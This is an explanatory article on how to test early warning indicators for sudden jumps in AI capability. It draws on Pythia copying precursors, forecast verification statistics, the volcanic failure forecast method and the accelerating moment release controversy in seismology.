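# Testing early warning indicators for sudden jumps in AI capability

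## What an early warning indicator claims, and what a capability jump is

An early warning indicator is a measurement that someone claims will change in a recognisable way before some event. Seismologists have looked for such signals before earthquakes, volcanologists before eruptions and materials scientists before fractures. AI researchers are now looking for them before sudden gains in what AI systems can do. Testing an indicator mostly means counting how often it changed before an event and how often it changed with no event following, and measuring how much notice it gave.

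One small example comes from Pythia, a family of openly published language models whose makers saved copies, or checkpoints, at intervals during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested five Pythia training runs for the ability to copy. When a model that can copy is given the same random string of tokens (word fragments) twice, it predicts the second pass far better than the first. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the improvement was 0.022 nats (a unit of log-probability), making the correct token about 2% more probable. At the next checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement was 9.7 nats, making the correct token roughly 16,000 times as probable.

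The copying score gave no warning, because it stayed near zero until the model could copy. But copying depends on two components inside the model. The previous-token head looks back at the token just before the current one. The induction head uses that information to find where the current token appeared earlier and repeats whatever came next. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token head's score had already reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the induction head's score was 0.019. Anyone who knew to watch the previous-token head could have warned of the jump one checkpoint early. A threshold on training loss (the model's average prediction error), chosen with full hindsight, also gave some warning, but the previous-token head did better in four of the five runs.

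That is encouraging, but a tester also needs to know how often the first component forms in a model that never learns to copy. The five runs can't show this, because all of them acquired the ability, and at the same point in training.

A small model that repeats random strings is harmless, but an ability with serious consequences could arrive in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that specific capabilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. These "emergent capabilities" make planning harder because planners cannot easily anticipate when a system will acquire a strategically relevant skill. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a dangerous skill gained suddenly is much harder to contain than one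 that develops predictably, because safeguards take time to prepare.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of models becoming sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. This example is awkward for anyone building an indicator because the jump came from a change in prompting, so a monitor attached to the training run might have had nothing to detect.

Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether new prediction methods will help. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that networks are so complex that predicting when one will reach the state in which a capability appears is practically impossible. Howe's title claims the opposite. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Havlík's argument is about inferring the behaviour of the whole network from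 that of individual neurons, while Howe watches for one component that forms before another. Havlík himself compares networks to the weather, which is chaotic but can still be forecast. Howe's evidence, however, covers a single ability in small models and does not address Havlík's claim as it applies to abilities whose components nobody has identified.

### Alarms, hits and false alarms

A precursor indicator is a measured quantity that someone claims will change in a recognisable way before an event. It yields a forecast only when paired with a rule. When Howe extended his test to other model families, he raised an alarm once the previous-token score reached 0.10 and counted the event once the copying improvement reached 2 nats. The event needs as firm a definition as the alarm. Howe had first defined it as the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score. A single outlier late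 in one run made that definition fail, and a run's maximum is unknown until the run is over.

Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event, and it can be hard to measure. In OLMo-2, another open model family, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, but the model could not yet copy. Copying appeared somewhere between that checkpoint and the next public one, at 21 billion tokens.

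Lead time can also be negative, which a detection score alone does not show. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, as alarms for answers that degenerate into repetitive loops. For the Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. For two other models, Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began.

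The remaining terms are easiest to see in a table with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster divides a period of history into 100 windows of equal length and records whether the indicator raised an alarm at the start of each window and whether the event then occurred.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all windows in which the event occurs (here 10 of 100, or 10%). The hit rate is the share of events that an alarm preceded (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of windows without an event in which the indicator raised an alarm (18 of 90, or 20%). Alarm precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an event (8 of 26, or about 31%).

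People mix up the last two figures. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet windows that set off an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. When quiet windows heavily outnumber events, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. In this table the false-alarm rate is 20%, but fewer than one in three alarms is genuine. Someone deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the precision.

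Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76. That number is the share of warnings that failed, which meteorologists call the false alarm *ratio* and which equals one minus the precision. A false alarm rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued warnings on about three quarters of the occasions when no tornado came. The team corrected the term in a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) and reported that 10 of 26 articles using these terms in American Meteorological Society journals had used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

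Overall accuracy can be misleading when jumps are rare. The invented indicator classifies 80 of the 100 windows correctly, but a forecaster who never raised an alarm would classify 90 correctly. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, warns in its guide to checking forecasts that the most common outcome, "no event", dominates the accuracy score for rare weather.

In AI training, the natural unit for counting false alarms is often a whole run rather than a window of time. False alarms are counted on negative runs, which are training runs where the capability never appears. Howe separates several kinds. Some runs would have acquired the ability with a larger training budget, so an alarm on one of them may be justified. In others, the model has learned the wrong structure. He built others so that the ability could not form, for instance by removing repetition from the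 training text, which leaves the model no reason to learn copying. Only runs where the ability is blocked give a clean false-alarm rate.

### Whether, when and how large

"Something big is coming" combines three separate claims: that an event will happen, that it will happen by some date, and that it will be of some size. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) requires an earthquake prediction to define the date and time, the location and the magnitude. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* page adds a probability and a reason to these requirements. In a forecast about AI, the ability in question takes the place of location. A forecast without these specifics can hardly fail. USGS gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days, which some earthquake will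 always satisfy. The forecast "Some model will set a new record on some test this quarter" has the same problem.

We can sometimes know how large an event can be without knowing when it will happen. An earthquake's magnitude depends on the length of the fault, and USGS rules out a magnitude 10 earthquake in any year because no known fault is long enough to produce one. Howe's indicator helps predict timing instead. The formation of a previous-token head is evidence that copying will follow, and of roughly when, but it doesn't show how well the finished model will copy, beyond the 2 nats that define the event.

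Forecasters often date an event with a time-to-failure fit. They fit an accelerating curve to a precursor and take the time at which the curve becomes infinite, its finite-time singularity, as the event's date. This method doesn't predict the event's size, since nothing real becomes infinite. A bounded magnitude forecast gives the size as a probability distribution between a stated minimum and maximum. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler example that includes a probability, a period and a minimum size: a 30% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more near Los Angeles within ten years. Anyone can check this forecast later, although one outcome would be little evidence of whether 30% was the right number.

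### Measuring a jump, on two time axes

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluation organisation METR converts benchmark results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best models of 2025 had a time horizon of about 2.5 hours at 50% success, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model.

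A capability jump is a rise in measured ability that exceeds, by a margin stated in advance, what a stated trend predicts. Whether a result counts as a jump depends on both the trend and the margin. Suppose the trend is a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, the average that Bengio and colleagues report over six years, and the margin is a factor of two. If the best model today has a horizon of one hour, the trend predicts two hours in seven months, and a model that reached four hours by then would count as a jump. If the forecaster had instead stated a doubling time of four months, the trend would predict about 3.4 hours, and the same model would be close to the trend. A forecaster who picks the trend after seeing the result can therefore choose whether it counts as a jump.

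Researchers study jumps on two time axes. The first is training steps within a single run, where new abilities appear between checkpoints, as in Pythia. A researcher with modest hardware can repeat a small run dozens of times with different random seeds, measure it as often as she likes, and build negative runs, in which the jump doesn't happen. The second axis is successive model releases, which have only one history. Each new model may differ from the last in size, data, training method and the tools around it, and nobody can rerun 2025 without the jump to see whether the indicator would still have given a warning.

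Comparisons of models by size are similar to the second axis, because every point is a finished model, but they order models by size rather than date. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, recount the standard example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether the scoring method creates such leaps. Either way, these three points can't show how steep the rise was, because the last two models differ in size more than thirteenfold, with no measurement in between.

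Evidence that an indicator works on one axis, whether training time within a run or successive model releases, is not evidence that it works on the other. Even if a previous-token head formed a billion tokens before copying in every training run, that would be no evidence that a bend in the ECI precedes a jump in the next release.

### Old data, replayed data and new data

Three kinds of test are in use, and they differ in what the forecaster could have known. In a retrospective test, the forecaster builds the rule when the events are already known. Zhang and colleagues warn that modellers may then unknowingly tailor a model to the known outcomes. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) points out that a good result may show only that a model fits the data used to calibrate it, whereas a bad one means that the forecast cannot adequately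 explain even the past.

A pseudo-prospective test replays old data in order. The forecaster calibrates the rule on everything up to some date, forecasts the period after it, and scores the result. This keeps later data out of the calculation, but the forecaster may still have chosen this indicator over others because he remembers what happened. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) therefore treats such replays as preparation for, or a complement to, prospective testing.

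A real test is prospective, meaning that it uses events that had not happened when the forecaster recorded the forecast. It requires a frozen rule, with every constant fixed and recorded before the test data exist. In Howe's strict version, the forecaster freezes every constant, produces fresh runs and scores them once. In *Developing, testing, and communicating earthquake forecasts*, Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024) found that the experts they consulted did not agree on strict requirements for models but encouraged prospective testing and comparison against benchmarks, which in seismology means reference models.

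An indicator can give a signal by chance, so the tester needs to compare its results on the real data with its results under a null model, which is a model of the data that contains no precursor. For AI releases, the null model might be a steady trend plus random scatter. The tester generates a thousand artificial histories from it, applies the indicator to each, and counts how many produce an alarm. If 300 do, a single alarm in the real record is weak evidence of a precursor. An indicator should also predict better than a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run average or "no change".

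Many studies skip this step. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 77 articles on neural networks for earthquake forecasting, of which only 47% included any baseline. In their own survey of 141 papers, 66.9% did. They also describe a 13,000-parameter network, published in *Nature*, for forecasting where aftershocks would strike. Two other researchers later obtained the same results with a two-parameter model.

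## How a time-to-failure forecast is fitted

A time-to-failure fit has only three parameters: the date of the event, an exponent that sets how sharply the signal accelerates towards that date, and a scale. Researchers developed it in the 1980s to forecast landslides. In 1988 Barry Voight applied it to volcanic eruptions, and volcanologists now call it the failure forecast method.

### From an accelerating signal to a date

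Voight's relation concerns a precursor that accumulates, such as the number of small earthquakes under a volcano or the distance a hillside has slipped. The rate is how fast the total grows, and the acceleration is how fast the rate grows. Voight proposed that, at constant stress and temperature, the acceleration is proportional to a power of the rate:

acceleration = K × rate^α

K and α are constants. *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (Bell, Naylor and colleagues, 2011) gives the observed range of α as 1 to 2. The relation describes a feedback in which a higher rate brings a higher acceleration, which raises the rate further. If α is 2, doubling the rate quadruples the acceleration.

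To get a date out of this, write x for the rate, so that dx/dt = K x^α. The derivative of x^(1−α) is (1−α) x^(−α) dx/dt, which by Voight's relation equals (1−α)K. That is a constant, so x^(1−α) changes at a steady pace, and when α is greater than 1 it falls. Call the time at which it reaches zero the failure time, tf:

x^(1−α) = (α−1) K (tf − t)

Solving for the rate gives the curve that forecasters fit:

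rate = k (tf − t)^(−p), where p = 1/(α−1)

The scale k depends on K and α. As t approaches tf, the bracket shrinks to zero and the rate becomes infinite, which is the finite-time singularity. If α is exactly 1, the rate grows exponentially instead and never becomes infinite. So the fit can produce a date only if the forecaster assumes or estimates that α is greater than 1.

The easiest case is α = 2, which makes p = 1. The equation then becomes 1/rate = K(tf − t), so a plot of the inverse rate against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the failure time. A forecaster can find the date by extending the line to zero with a ruler.

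Suppose a hypothetical precursor occurs 2 times per week in week 0, then 2.5, 3.3 and 5 times per week in weeks 2, 4 and 6. The inverse rates are 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. They fall by 0.10 every two weeks, so they reach zero at week 10 if that trend continues. The rate takes five weeks to double from 2 to 4, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

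Real readings scatter around a line. If the last inverse rate is 0.25 instead of 0.20, for example, the four points no longer lie on a line, and the forecaster needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Here that line is 0.49 − 0.0425t, which reaches zero at about week 11.5. An inverse rate of 0.25 means there were four events in the last week instead of five, so a difference of one event moved the forecast by about a week and a half. When the true average is five events a week, about 44% of weeks have four or fewer by chance.

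A forecaster also has to wait before relying on the line. Kilburn (2018), in *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions*, advises against proposing a straight-line trend until the inverse rate has halved, which takes at least half of the trend's duration. In the example, this leaves at most five weeks of lead time. At the type of volcano he discusses, the final acceleration lasts around ten days, so the lead time is only a few days.

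In *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time* (1991), Voight and Cornelius showed how the inverse-rate plot might have predicted two past episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens and two past explosive eruptions at Redoubt, in Alaska. In *Graphical and PC-software analysis of volcano eruption precursors* (1995), they still called the method experimental and advised using it with judgement during a crisis.

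### Why least squares gives dates that are too early

Least squares is valid here only if the readings have Gaussian (bell-shaped) scatter around the line. Event counts instead follow, at least roughly, a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Taking the inverse distorts the scatter further.

Suppose that every reading in the invented example is off by one event per week, too high or too low with equal chance. A true rate of 2 then appears as 1 or 3, giving an inverse rate of 1.00 or 0.33. These average 0.67, well above the correct 0.50. A true rate of 5 appears as 4 or 6, and its inverse rates average 0.21, close to the correct 0.20. The early inverse rates are therefore too high on average while the late ones are nearly right, which makes the fitted line too steep. A least-squares line through the four average values reaches zero around week 8.5 instead of week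 10.

Bell, Naylor and colleagues found the same bias on a larger scale. They simulated sequences with a known failure time of 1,000 days and an exponent p of 0.8, then forecast the failure time repeatedly as each sequence advanced. In 200 sequences of strain (how much a material has deformed), the least-squares forecasts converged slowly, and all those made in the last third of the period were too early. Forecasts from simulated earthquake counts were also too early on average.

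Their alternative leaves the data as they are. For any candidate curve, a computer can calculate how probable the observed counts would be if the true rate followed that curve, with Poisson scatter around it. The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the observed counts most probable. Bell and his co-authors used a generalised linear model, a standard statistical routine, to fit the rate as (a + bt)^(−p), which gives a failure time of −a/b. For strain measurements, they used Gaussian scatter instead of Poisson. On the simulated data, the average error was close to zero and the forecasts varied much less.

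This is a favourable test, because the team generated the data from the curve and kind of scatter that the new method assumes, and supplied the right exponent. The team also tried both methods on a harder test, using real data from two laboratory experiments in which sandstone deformed slowly under load until it broke. They measured strain in one experiment and acoustic emissions, the tiny cracking sounds of fracturing rock, in the other. Maximum likelihood came closer to the true failure time in both.

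For the earthquakes before the 1989 eruption of Mt Etna, least squares and maximum likelihood both gave dates that were consistently too early, but the maximum-likelihood dates were much closer to the actual date. Least squares routinely gave a failure time that had already passed when the forecast was made.

All of these tests on real data were retrospective. The team took the exponents from analyses of the same sequences they were forecasting. In the laboratory tests, they fitted only the final third of each record, which nobody can identify until the sample has broken. They left prospective tests to future work.

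### Choosing between a power law and an exponential

Better statistics help only if the fitted curve has the right form. The obvious alternative is an exponential, which has no built-in failure date, so a forecaster who uses one has to specify separately what level of strain or activity would trigger the event.

Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, compared the two curves on real and simulated sequences. Earlier researchers had often fitted the running total of earthquakes by least squares and reported how closely the curve followed it. That procedure is invalid, because each running total contains all the earlier ones, so the errors are not independent. The team instead fitted both curves to the individual event times by maximum likelihood and compared them with the Bayesian information criterion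 (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + P ln(n)

L is the likelihood of the observations under the model, P is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The model with the lower BIC is preferred, and each extra parameter adds a penalty. Both curves here had two parameters, so the penalties cancelled and the comparison depended only on likelihood. A BIC difference of d means the data are exp(d/2) times as probable under the preferred curve.

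In a test on 500 simulated sequences of each type, the criterion picked the right curve 70% of the time with 20 events per sequence, 90% with 100 events, and 99% with 1,000. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The results on real sequences were mixed:

| Sequence | Preferred curve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandstone sample under constant load | Power law | Only the power law fits the final acceleration (p = 0.9) |
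| Mt Etna, before the 1989 eruption | Power law | BIC difference 21, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10,000 |
| Kilauea, before two underground intrusions of magma in 1981 and 1982 | Exponential | BIC differences 11 and 14, likelihood ratios of roughly 100 and 1,000 |
| Mauna Loa, before the 1984 eruption | Exponential | The data lie systematically below and then above the power law |
| Kilauea, before the 1983 eruption | Neither | Far too many readings fall outside the expected scatter |

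A curve can describe a finished sequence very well and still predict its end date poorly, as at Etna. The power law fitted better than the exponential there by a factor of about 10,000, but the dates it gave in the group's other study were too early, even with the better method of fitting.

The comparison also depends heavily on the last few readings. Bell and colleagues cut off a simulated power-law sequence 20 days before its singularity and treated the cut as the eruption. The exponential then fitted slightly better than the power law, by a factor of 1.6, because the curves differ mostly at the end, which a forecaster hasn't seen yet. The researchers had also supplied the failure time to the fitting program. They concluded that both the choice of curve and the predicted date are likely to be reliable only a short time in advance. Chastin and Main (2003), in *Statistical analysis of daily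 seismic event rate as a precursor*, had compared several time-to-failure models and similarly considered only a short-term forecast achievable from the inverse rate.

### When the exponent is unknown

Most live forecasts assume p = 1, because the inverse rate then follows a straight line, but the true exponent is often different. Etna's p of 0.6, for example, corresponds to an α of about 2.7, which is outside the usual range of 1 to 2.

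Assuming the wrong exponent causes a systematic error that is easy to calculate. Suppose the true exponent is p and the forecaster assumes q. She plots rate^(−1/q), expecting a straight line, but this quantity is proportional to (tf − t)^(p/q), which is a curve. If she extends the tangent at the current moment to zero, her estimate of the time remaining is the true time remaining multiplied by q/p. If she assumes q = 1 when p = 0.5, her estimate will always be twice the true time remaining.

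The table shows how this affects the forecast for an event due at week 10 when the forecaster assumes p = 1 and has perfect data.

| Week of the forecast | Date given if true p = 0.5 | Date given if true p = 1 | Date given if true p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Week 20 | Week 10 | Week 5 |
| 2 | Week 18 | Week 10 | Week 6 |
| 4 | Week 16 | Week 10 | Week 7 |
| 6 | Week 14 | Week 10 | Week 8 |

The errors are large, but they follow a pattern. In each column the forecast date moves by the same amount every two weeks. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time*, built a method on this regularity. If T is the forecast date and t the current date, then

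T = (q/p) tf + (1 − q/p) t

This is a straight line in t, whatever exponent the forecaster assumed. When t reaches tf, T equals tf. So she can find tf without knowing p by plotting her successive forecasts against the dates she made them, extending the line they form, and finding where it meets the line T = t. The two lines meet at week 10 both in the column for p = 0.5, where the forecasts fall by one week per week, and in the column for p = 2, where they rise by half a week per week.

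Hao and his co-authors recommend assuming an exponent of either 1 or 0.5. Alternatively, a forecaster can choose two exponents, plot a series of forecasts for each, and extend the two lines until they cross. The crossing point is then the predicted failure time. In compression tests on rock, the true exponent has usually been between 0.5 and 1. When it is, assuming 1 gives an upper bound on the failure time at every step, and assuming 0.5 gives a lower bound.

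The method is sensitive to noise because it extrapolates from a series of forecasts, each of which is already an extrapolation from a few recent readings. In the team's simulations, noise of about a thousandth of the signal made the early estimates fluctuate considerably when each used only a few readings. The team advises using more readings per estimate early on, when the inverse rate changes slowly, and fewer near the end. This is sensible, but a forecaster working in real time has to decide when to switch, and that decision can change the predicted date.

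The team tested the method on simulated data, three laboratory experiments and tilt measurements from one volcano, where the exponent was 1.84. For the volcano, the intersection points did not quite coincide but lay within two days of one another. The word "pseudoprospective" in the title is accurate, because the team replayed finished records step by step, knowing when each sample had broken and when the volcano had erupted. Without a rule fixed in advance, they chose to apply the method to the final stage of acceleration, and to use five readings for each of the first four volcano estimates and three for the rest. They noted that unconscious bias is always possible in practical forecasts.

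*A doubly stochastic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method* (Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues, 2018) adds random noise to Voight's relation itself to estimate the uncertainty in the forecast date. The signal can stray from the ideal curve but tends to drift back, with a typical disturbance losing 63% of its size in 15 days. A computer simulates thousands of possible continuations and records when each reaches failure, which gives a probability distribution for the date. The method is "doubly" stochastic because the simulations vary both the fitted line and the noise around it. Some continuations never reach failure, so the forecast can include a probability that no failure occurs.

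The team used two techniques to estimate the exponent, α. The first plots the logarithm of the acceleration against the logarithm of the rate, which gives a line of slope α. It can be used without knowing the outcome, but accelerations calculated from noisy rates scatter badly. The second, the "hindsight technique", plots the rate against the time remaining until failure, so it requires the failure date.

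How the exponent was estimated made more difference than the noise model did. The team examined six records from past eruptions and landslides, first using all the data up to the event. The classical fit gave the actual day of failure a probability above 15% in four of five cases when the exponents came from the hindsight technique, but below 5% in four of five when they were estimated without the failure date. For tilt measurements before a 1982 eruption of Mount St Helens, the classical fit was 6 days late with the hindsight exponent and 30 days late without it. The doubly stochastic version reduced some of these errors, mainly by allowing a wider range of dates.

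The team then ran a test closer to a real forecast on two of the records, using only data from before a cut-off. For Mount St Helens in 1982, with measurements of the crater floor from 40 to 20 days before the eruption, the classical method's average predicted date was 90 days late and the doubly stochastic method's was 57 days late. The simulations also gave a probability of more than 15% that failure would never come. With data up to 15 days before the eruption, the errors shrank to 37 and 30 days. The average date came close to the actual one only with the latest window. The results were better for Bezymyanny, a volcano in the Soviet Union that erupted in 1960. With data ending 17 days before that eruption, the classical average was 21 days late and the doubly stochastic one 5 days late.

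But these tests were retrospective too. The eruptions were decades old, and the team held the exponent fixed throughout, using a value for Bezymyanny that came from the hindsight technique. Those forecasts therefore contained information about the eruption date that nobody could have had in 1960. The published version of the method, *Probabilistic Enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method Using a Stochastic Differential Equation* (2019), includes uncertainty about the exponent, α, in its classical simulation, but the problem persists. For fault movements at Mount St Helens in 1981, the average forecast date was one day early with the hindsight exponent, but 11 to 14 days late, outside the stated uncertainty range, when the exponent was estimated without hindsight.

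A forecaster can check as events unfold whether her successive predicted failure dates have begun to converge. In *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures*, Leinauer, Weber and colleagues (2022) look for the point at which unstable, diverging forecasts start to converge. They think the method needs further validation on multiple datasets before wider use.

### Where the physics supports the curve

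The case for the curve is strongest for a rock sample in a press. In the sandstone experiment that favoured the power law, the experimenters knew that the sample would break. They held it at a constant stress of 125 megapascals, a high proportion of what would break it quickly, and waited about 3,600 minutes for the final acceleration. Stress concentrates at the tips of small cracks, so each crack that grows makes further growth easier, until cracks link up across the sample. This process is a physical cause for the feedback in Voight's relation, and the singularity corresponds to the moment when cracks join without pause.

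Kilburn derives Voight's relation for volcanoes from this kind of fracturing. In his model, a pressurised body of magma stretches the crust. At first the rock stores most of the added energy elastically, and the number of small earthquakes per day grows exponentially (α = 1). Once the rock can store no more, further stress fractures it, and the earthquake rate can follow the hyperbolic curve with α = 2. He suspects that values between 1 and 2 may be artefacts of fitting a single curve across both stages.

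At Soufrière Hills, a volcano on Montserrat, earthquake rates grew exponentially from January to July 1995, stayed level at about 17 per day from mid-August to the end of September, and rose hyperbolically in the first two weeks of November. Kilburn's inverse-rate line for those two weeks starts at 0.037 and falls by 0.0024 per day, so it reaches zero after about 15 days. The volcano erupted on 15 November. A fit to the exponential stage in July would have given no date, and the level stretch could easily have looked like a return to calm.

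The physics also provides a check that doesn't depend on how well the line fits. Kilburn calculates from the strength and stiffness of ordinary crustal rock that the slope of the inverse-rate line should lie between about 0.001 and 0.01 per earthquake. The observed slopes were 0.0024 at Soufrière Hills and 0.0064 at Pinatubo, in the Philippines, before its 1991 eruption. He suggests that a much steeper line may be spurious.

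Even for rock, the relation holds only when stress builds at a constant rate. *A relation to predict the failure of materials* reaches the same restriction from a more general equation, which reduces to Voight's only in that case. At Rabaul, a large volcanic crater in Papua New Guinea, stress built at a varying rate during the 23 years of unrest before the 1994 eruption. Earthquake and uplift rates peaked about halfway through, in a crisis between 1983 and 1985 that ended without an eruption. Voight's relation did not fit the record for about the first 20 years, and the hyperbolic rise appeared only in the last two years.

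The forecast also depends on which precursor is used. Before a 1972 eruption on Kilauea, the number of earthquakes accelerated while the ground deformed at a constant rate, so the two measurements would have supported different forecasts. The fitted curve estimates when the rock will break, but an eruption follows only if the break reaches the magma and the magma has enough pressure to rise through it. Similar accelerations have preceded intrusions, in which magma moved underground without erupting.

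Forecasters have fitted curves of this family to earthquake records, world population and AI progress, where the physical argument is weaker or absent. Fitting one to a series of AI benchmark results means assuming that progress feeds back on itself with a fixed exponent greater than 1. It also means assuming that outside drivers of progress, such as spending on computing power, act as a steady load, and that a capability jump will come at or near the date when the curve becomes infinite. Experimenters can test these assumptions for rock by breaking more samples. Nobody has measured a "strength" for AI releases from which to calculate the expected slope, so the forecast and the evidence for it both have to come from the same fit.

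A close fit is weak evidence on its own. Chastin and Main found that Voight's equation was a good fit for both the earthquakes before eruptions and the background earthquakes between them.

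## How searching for acceleration can create it

Earthquake research has a well-documented case in which close fits proved to be weak evidence. Accelerating moment release is the claim that smaller earthquakes speed up across a wide region in the years before a large one ("moment" measures an earthquake's size). *Dragon-kings* (2012) traces the idea to 1990, when Sykes and Jaumé described such an acceleration with an exponential curve. In 1993, Bufe and Varnes switched to a power law and fitted it to the records before earthquakes that had already happened. Many others followed, and Mignan (2018) tested text classifiers on a hundred articles about the subject published between 1988 and 2010.

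### How seismologists measured the acceleration

Bowman, Ouillon and colleagues (1998), in *An Observational Test of the Critical Earthquake Concept*, turned the idea into a procedure that others could repeat. An analyst starts with a catalogue, which lists the time, place and magnitude of each recorded earthquake. She draws a circle around the large earthquake, called the main shock, and picks a start date and a minimum magnitude. She then computes the cumulative Benioff strain, a running total of the square roots of the earthquakes' energies:

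ε(t) = √E₁ + √E₂ + … + √E_N

N is the number of earthquakes up to time t. Energy grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so its square root grows about 5.6-fold. One earthquake of magnitude 6 adds as much to the total as 32 earthquakes of magnitude 4, so a few large events can determine the shape of the whole curve.

The analyst fits a straight line to this total, and also a power law:

ε(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m

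B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the curve gets steeper until it becomes vertical at tc. This is the time-to-failure curve in cumulative form, with p = 1 − m. But here the analyst sets the failure time tc to the date of the main shock instead of estimating it, and sets A to the running total including the main shock, so the fit already contains the date and size of the event.

The measure of acceleration is the ratio of the two fitting errors:

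C = (root-mean-square error of the power law) / (root-mean-square error of the straight line)

A C of 1 means the power law fits no better than the line. Bowman's team counted a C of 0.7 or less as a detection, and reported a detection before each of the eight Californian earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more between 1950 and 1994. They estimated that random catalogues would produce such a low value half the time, so eight detections by chance would have a probability of 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256.

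### Thousands of search windows for each earthquake

That calculation does not account for how the team chose the circles. For each earthquake, they adjusted the radius until C was as low as possible, and they apparently did the same with the start date. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, got very similar results from an automatic search that tried every radius from 20 to 1,000 km in steps of 20 km, and every start year from the beginning of the catalogue to the year before the main shock. For an earthquake in 1992 and a catalogue that begins in 1950, that gives 50 radii and 42 start years, or 2,100 search windows.

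The lowest of many noisy values is low even when no window contains a real acceleration. The windows overlap, so they aren't 2,100 independent attempts, but the effect is still large. In *An observational test of the origin of accelerating moment release*, Mignan, Bowman and King (2006) ran a similar search on 1,000 catalogues of earthquakes scattered at random. About half of the catalogues gave a C below 0.6.

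The windows that produced the lowest C before each earthquake also varied widely. The table gives their radius and duration for four of the eight earthquakes. Its last column is for the opposite pattern, a slowdown.

| Earthquake | Acceleration, Bowman and colleagues | Acceleration, Hardebeck and colleagues | Deceleration, Hardebeck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Fernando, 1971 | 100 km, 4 years | 140 km, 9 years | 420 km, 21 years |
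| Coalinga, 1983 | 175 km, 3 years | 180 km, 4 years | 140 km, 12 years |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 200 km, 79 years | 60 km, 79 years | 300 km, 7 years |
| Northridge, 1994 | 73 km, 2 years | 380 km, 38 years | 120 km, 6 years |

C can change sharply when a slightly larger circle takes in one more cluster of earthquakes. If a gradual build-up of stress across a region caused the acceleration, the region's exact boundaries should matter little. For Northridge, the two teams found their best acceleration in almost entirely different windows.

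The choice of start date can also create apparent acceleration. Bowman's team mostly used data from after 1950 but went back to 1910 for two of the earthquakes. Seismic networks improved over those decades and recorded more of the earthquakes that occurred, which looks like acceleration in a catalogue. Hardebeck and colleagues call such exceptions "special pleading". A fair comparison on simulated data requires knowing what exceptions the analyst would have made with that data.

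Case studies don't show any of this, because each one reports only the window that worked. In 1988 Reasenberg and Matthews looked for changes in the earthquake rate before 32 main shocks in central California and Japan. At the 90% confidence level, they found a significant increase before four, a significant decrease before three and no significant change before the other 25. Any of the seven could have been published as an example of a precursor. But a test at that level gives a false positive one time in ten, so about three of the 32 sequences should show a significant change by chance, and more if the analyst tests for increases and decreases separately.

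### Searching for the opposite pattern

Hardebeck and her co-authors looked for deceleration before the eight earthquakes that Bowman's team had cited as evidence of acceleration. They changed the allowed range of m so that the curve flattened with time, and they estimated A from the fit, because fixing it at a total that includes the main shock would hide any slowdown. They found deceleration before all eight, with C below 0.7 each time. When they extended both searches to every earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in California and Nevada since 1950, clear decelerations were nearly as common as clear accelerations.

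The record before the 2004 Sumatra earthquake can show seismic activity either accelerating or slowing, depending on when the window starts. Two studies had reported an acceleration beginning around 1980. In June 2000 there were two earthquakes of magnitude 7.9, one in Sumatra and one in the Indian Ocean. They come near the end of a window that starts in 1980, so the cumulative total curves upwards, but near the beginning of one that starts around 2000, so the total flattens out.

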